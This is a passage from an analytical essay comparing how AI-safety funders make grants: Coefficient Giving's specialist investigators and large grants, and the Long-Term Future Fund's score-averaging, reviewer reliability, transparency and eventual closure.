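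An outsider would have had trouble finding out why the second grant was so much bigger. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy named the committee as the investigator, said that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before, and attributed the amount to the committee's "aggregated judgments". The committee may have made MIRI accountable to more people, but it gave the public no individual to question about the grant.

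Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two of its grantmaking teams. It doesn't appear to have published an assessment of the experiment or a reason for ending it. This is a pity, since few funders have tried both methods on the same grantees.

### Three investigators and $150 million

The most obvious weakness of relying on specialists is that Coefficient Giving has too few of them. Its technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025. The team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $150 million in 2025, or about $50 million per investigator. The AI governance team directed at least another $140 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 hiring notice. The division containing both teams expected to grant around $1 billion in 2026 across AI and biosecurity, and described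 its biggest constraint as "people, not funding".

This shortage affects applicants. In Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the technical team said it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals and hoped that new staff would let it reopen its call for proposals, perhaps permanently. A Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that by May 2026 staff had closed a call to free time for designing new organisations and recruiting founders. In a 2025 notice for a governance role, Coefficient Giving told candidates to expect to spend most of their time on such work rather than on incoming proposals. This may well produce better projects, but it disadvantages applicants whom no officer already knows. It also means that an officer may later have to judge an organisation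 they helped to create.

With so few officers, the field lacks funding in areas they don't know well. The technical team expects to rely on its grantmakers' own views about individual grants and often about entire research agendas. A colleague of Mendel commented that, without him, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) and theory, because the colleague didn't know those areas nearly as well. Another commenter thought that most of Coefficient's grantmakers still didn't understand the hardest technical problems well, and that hiring one person who did might double the amount of really well-directed money.

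Mendel said the team doesn't hire more people because few suitable researchers apply, and that he was the only candidate left when he got his offer. The team planned to lower its hiring bar slightly but feared the long-term effects of lowering it much further.

A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* who had sometimes served as a Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender found the title's claim hard to accept. The commenter argued that if the fund's temporary evaluators can direct millions of dollars well after a month or two of work, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if they can't, the fund should stop. A Coefficient staff member replied that good organisations may lack money because they want other funders, because additional funding for them doesn't meet Coefficient's bar, or because staff haven't had time to look at them again. The staff member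 also suspected that people with more time and context would reject some of the fund's grants, and said that creating new organisations takes far longer than responding to applications.

The reply explains why Coefficient wants specialists for new projects. It is less convincing for existing grantees, some of which were short of money because nobody had time to investigate them. For these grantees, a quick S-process-style round for well-known organisations might work better than waiting for an expert.

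### The largest grants and the cost of a refusal

Coefficient can make large grants quickly. In July 2026 Resolution, a new nonprofit that uses AI to help develop rigorous methods for aligning AI, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant consists of $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to the same announcement, while Coefficient's usual estimate for complex grants is four to six months. Six weeks of intensive work could still be a thorough investigation, but it is up to Coefficient to show that it was, particularly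 because its own guidelines once called for more investigation of larger grants.

This grant is almost five times the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2025 round. Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first, and Resolution would have trouble replacing the money if Coefficient did not renew the grant. Other organisations also depend heavily on Coefficient. Kairos, which helps people enter the field, received $50 million from it for two years.

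Resolution plans to seek other funders once it has results, and some grantees have already found them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient among FAR.AI's main supporters. But the Coefficient staff member who answered the former recommender acknowledged that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient's.

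A refusal can also put off other donors, who may assume that Coefficient found something wrong when it only ran out of time. One commenter suggested an easy remedy, which was for Coefficient to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had not fully funded particular applicants, so that the fund's recommenders could distinguish a bad project from one still awaiting review.

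## The Long-Term Future Fund: fund managers vote and the scores are averaged

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly served people whose projects were too small for Open Philanthropy and who couldn't wait for an S-process round. Its average grant in the year to March 2023 was about $34,600. In 2020, one of its managers said Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. The managers had other jobs, typically worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week, and decided most applications by scoring them instead of meeting to discuss them.

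### From application to decision

After a quick screening, which at one point removed about 40% of applications, each remaining application had one manager as its "principal investigator". The investigator read the application closely, often interviewed the applicant or contacted references, and wrote a short assessment. They then gave a score from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's public Q&A (2020). The fund averaged this score with any scores from colleagues and compared the result with its threshold. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which draws on some of the same people, uses the same scale and lets colleagues read the investigator's assessment before they score, according to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

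The threshold for an application's mean score was 2.5 in December 2020. It was 2.0 for a time before November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund raised it to 2.9 that summer because donations had fallen. The managers estimated that they could lower it to 2.5 with $5 million to spend over six months, and to 2.0 with $7.5 million.

In spring 2019, the fund's members instead made decisions through "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion", according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). They entered votes and suggested amounts in a shared spreadsheet, and any member could veto any grant. The fund's 2023 description mentions no individual veto, only a promise not to fund projects the managers believe to be harmful on balance. Without a veto, a project with scores of 5, 5, 5 and −4 would have averaged 2.75 and passed a threshold of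 2.5, even though one manager thought it would do serious damage.

Over time, fewer people read each application. The fund stopped having everyone review every application and instead gave each investigator one to three colleagues for a second opinion. By 2023, according to the outgoing chair, only one manager looked at most applications, and the chair then checked the decision. The chair said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". In its busiest year, the fund decided most applications much as Coefficient Giving does, with one investigator and one approver, but spent far less time on each application.

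### How much the investigator counted

When several managers voted, the formula gave the investigator's score no extra weight, but with so few voters, any one score mattered a lot. For example, with four voters and a threshold of 2.5, the scores have to add up to at least 10. If the investigator gives a 5, the other three need to average only 1.67.

| Voters | Others' mean needed if the investigator gives 5 | Others' mean needed if the investigator gives 0 |
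| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The investigator also influences the other scores by writing the assessment. Colleagues who have not spoken to the applicant depend on the investigator to report what the references said and which risks are serious. Nobody has measured how far the managers move towards each other, but suppose, as an illustration, that each of the three colleagues settles halfway between their own score and the investigator's. If the investigator gives a 5 and the others would each have given 0, they give 2.5 instead, and the mean rises from 1.25 to 3.13. The investigator's score then has a weight of five eighths in the mean instead of a quarter. An investigator who gives a 5 could get the grant approved even if the others' own scores would have averaged −1.67.

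Averaging also cancels less error when the managers have all read the same assessment. If each manager's score is typically wrong by 2 points and the errors are independent, the mean of four scores is typically wrong by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean is typically wrong by about 1.6 points. If the investigator believed a misleading reference, it would probably shift all four scores in the same direction.

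In the 2020 question session, someone answering for the fund called averaging "near-optimal" because it lets an excited minority fund a grant that most of the committee wouldn't approve. The fund had five managers then, so two scores of 5 would get an application funded if the other three averaged 0.83. A single 5 would need the other four to average almost 1.9. Another person answering for the fund was less sure about the rule and wanted to re-examine past grants with widely spread scores, to see whether the fund should back anything that at least one manager was excited about. The fund doesn't appear to have published such a review.

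Score voting also relies on managers not to exaggerate, because it doesn't penalize them for doing so. A manager who thinks a project deserves a 3 can give it a 5 without having less to spend on anything else, whereas an S-process recommender who inflates one project's curve takes money from their other favourites. There is no evidence that the managers exaggerated their scores.

### What a few scores can tell a funder

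Research funders have studied reviewer disagreement much more than AI safety funders have. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

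Discussion made reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but not with reviewers on other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers might therefore have given similar scores after reading an assessment without becoming more accurate.

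People disagree partly because they use the scale differently. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that reviewers translated the number of weaknesses into scores differently. If one manager gives 3 to a project with two weaknesses and another gives 2, a threshold of 2.5 favors applicants who get the more generous manager. The S-process avoids this problem by never comparing one recommender's values with another's.

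The NIH result is extreme. As Hamilton's title suggests, the reviewers had to separate good applications from great ones, which is harder than separating good from bad. But agreement was still low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the NIH had turned down. Agreement is somewhat higher at other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, on a similar scale.

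If agreement between two individual reviewers is 0.3, the standard formula gives the mean of four independent scores a reliability of 0.63, and reaching 0.8 takes about ten reviewers. The fund never had close to ten people scoring an application. Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders for factors that might explain disagreement, including reviewers' experience and expertise, and found that most effects were small.

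The Long-Term Future Fund's applications probably varied more in quality than the NIH's, so its managers may have agreed more often overall. But the average score mattered most near the funding threshold, where applications were about equally good and reviewers are least reliable.

### How closely the managers looked

The managers concentrated on those borderline cases, which was a sensible use of their limited time. The Long-Term Future Fund said in 2023 that its scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers were mainly judging how likely an application was to pass. A 4 therefore did not reliably indicate a better project than a 3.5, so the fund could learn little by checking whether its highest-scoring grants had turned out best.

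Habryka, then a fund manager, estimated in 2019 that if a project required much skill, evaluating an applicant whom nobody on the committee knew took at least five extra hours, and often ten. He expected the average grant of this kind to do more harm than good if the fund made it without interviews and references. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. If it had screened out 40% of them and spent five to ten extra hours on each of the others, it would have needed roughly 2,600 to 5,300 extra hours. This would have taken five to eleven managers, each working 10 hours a week for 50 weeks and doing nothing else. The true requirement was lower because managers already knew some of the applicants, but this familiarity gave people in their circles an advantage. One former manager later wrote that they had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles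 with relatively little supervision.

The fund looks better when measured by hours of review per dollar granted. Habryka argued that it examined its grants more thoroughly for their size than almost any other funder in the field, and ten hours is a lot for a $35,000 grant. Managers agreed in 2020 that their light process wasn't adequate for large grants.

In 2023, fund managers said they disagreed about projects with both a large upside and a large downside, research that one manager thought might save the world and another thought useless, and requests for unusually high pay. They also disagreed more about governance, outreach and forecasting than about technical research, because the path from work to benefit is less direct in those areas.

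More reviewing time would not settle all of these disputes. When two managers disagree about whether a research agenda can work at all, averaging their scores doesn't improve the estimate the way averaging two careless measurements would. The result may just be a mediocre score that neither manager thinks the project deserves.

### Public reasons and the video game

The fund was at first unusually open about its reasoning. In April 2019 it granted $875,150 to 21 recipients, and Habryka (2019) explained the decisions and answered readers' questions. One reader calculated that neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found 20 of the 23 grants originally recommended, but many others criticised particular grants.

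By December 2020, an adviser to the fund agreed that some of those grants hadn't been good. A reader who had been suspicious in 2019 had come to think that quite a few of the strangest-looking ones were good. In the same session, one manager said that pressure towards lower-risk grants had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot". If so, public scrutiny made the fund more cautious even though the voting rule hadn't changed. Another manager thought the fund was close to neutral about risk, and noted that about twice as many people complained that it took too much risk as complained that it took too little.

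The explanations later became shorter. The chair then stopped requiring them, reasoning that the managers' time was better spent making more good grants. The chair replaced them with a database of grants and let some recipients stay out of it. This left donors with less information for judging a grant that looked odd.

In July 2022 the fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae found no mention of the game online (*Review of Past Grants*, 2024). Nicolae complained that EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund and three others, published little about what its grants achieved. He argued that donors expected the rigour of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed research on global health.

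The grant's primary evaluator replied in the comments on *Review of past grants* that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that the fund probably wouldn't make it again. The evaluator also said that most early-stage projects fail, that the grant was made when money was abundant, and that donors should not expect GiveWell's standards from anyone working on the long-term future. The fund's head added that, as far as he knew, the recipient had worked the promised hours. The fund had not paid the grant in staged instalments. He thought tying payments to results might have been better, but said it could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

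One failed game is weak evidence against hits-based giving. The stronger complaint was that nobody could check whether the successes made up for the failures. A commenter suggested spending 2% of the money on an outside evaluation, which would have been about $180,000 of the $9.1 million granted in the year to March 2023. The evaluator came forward and defended the decision, which showed that a grant can have an identifiable person behind it even when a committee averages its scores. But neither reply included the managers' scores, so donors still couldn't tell whether anyone on the committee had objected.

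### Waiting for part-time managers

The fund switched from three application rounds a year to rolling applications after Asya Bergal became chair in 2021. Applicants could apply whenever they needed money, but the managers had to track hundreds of separate deadlines alongside their other jobs. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median response took 29 days. The mean across the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited far longer than most.

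Even 54 days is quick compared with the S-process's six to eight months. But applicants couldn't rely on getting an answer in that time, and someone deciding whether to turn down a job may need one by a particular date. The fund eventually warned on its application form that it might miss such deadlines and advised people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too. In spring 2026 the director of EA Funds acknowledged that some applicants had still waited too long, and concluded that each fund needed full-time leadership.

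### Staff shared with Open Philanthropy

For some years, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were not very independent of each other, so rejection by both was weaker evidence against a project than two independent rejections would have been. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming the fund's chair, and held both jobs. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head, according to EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40% of the fund's money, and for a time it paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

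In 2023 the two organisations began to separate. Bergal agreed to step down as chair, and the head of EA Funds stopped reporting to Zabel and met another board member instead. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with an offer to add $2 for every $1 that others donated to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both organisations hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

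The separation was partial. Open Philanthropy still supplied two thirds of every matched donation, although outside donors now determined how much it gave. The new policy mainly concerned chairs, and Open Philanthropy's employees could still serve as ordinary fund managers. But sharing staff hadn't made the funders identical. Zabel wrote that the fund had supported projects that Open Philanthropy considered valuable but hadn't come across itself. An open application form can bring in such projects even when the people reading the applications know each other well.

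### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

By August 2026 the fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained the decision to close it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. His reasons included that other funders had started making the small grants that had once been hard to get, and that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. He did not cite the voting rule as a reason.

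Parikh also found that many of the most exciting grants were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, grants to companies, and grants for work close to policy. Parikh had gradually begun to consider only grants the Centre could easily handle. Such caution can exclude a project before anyone scores it, whatever the voting rule.

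Parikh and EA Funds disagreed about who makes a good grantmaker. EA Funds wanted full-time staff, who can answer applicants on time and explain decisions to donors. Parikh thought full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research and with building organisations to develop deep views of their own. The fund had deliberately relied on part-time managers who spent most of their week doing such work, partly to improve their judgment, but this arrangement also made applicants wait.

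About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects. They planned to distribute most of that through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where some of the managers were evaluators. The fund had averaged its managers' scores, but it would spend much of its last money through a version of the S-process. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on this money. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the larger conflict of interest was in funding friends and former colleagues.

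The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, Parikh advises it, and EA Funds was hiring a full-time associate program officer for it. The fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and takes applications at any time. It has promised quarterly reports with sample explanations of its decisions, with the first report due before the end of 2026. It has not yet committed to a response time.

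Neither the launch announcement nor EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page explains how the staff make decisions or mentions scores, votes or a threshold. Because a head and one program officer do most of the work, the fund may end up closer to Coefficient Giving's model than to its predecessor's. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the fund as a supported programme but says that its favourable 2023 evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund does not apply to the new fund, because the managers and the remit have changed.
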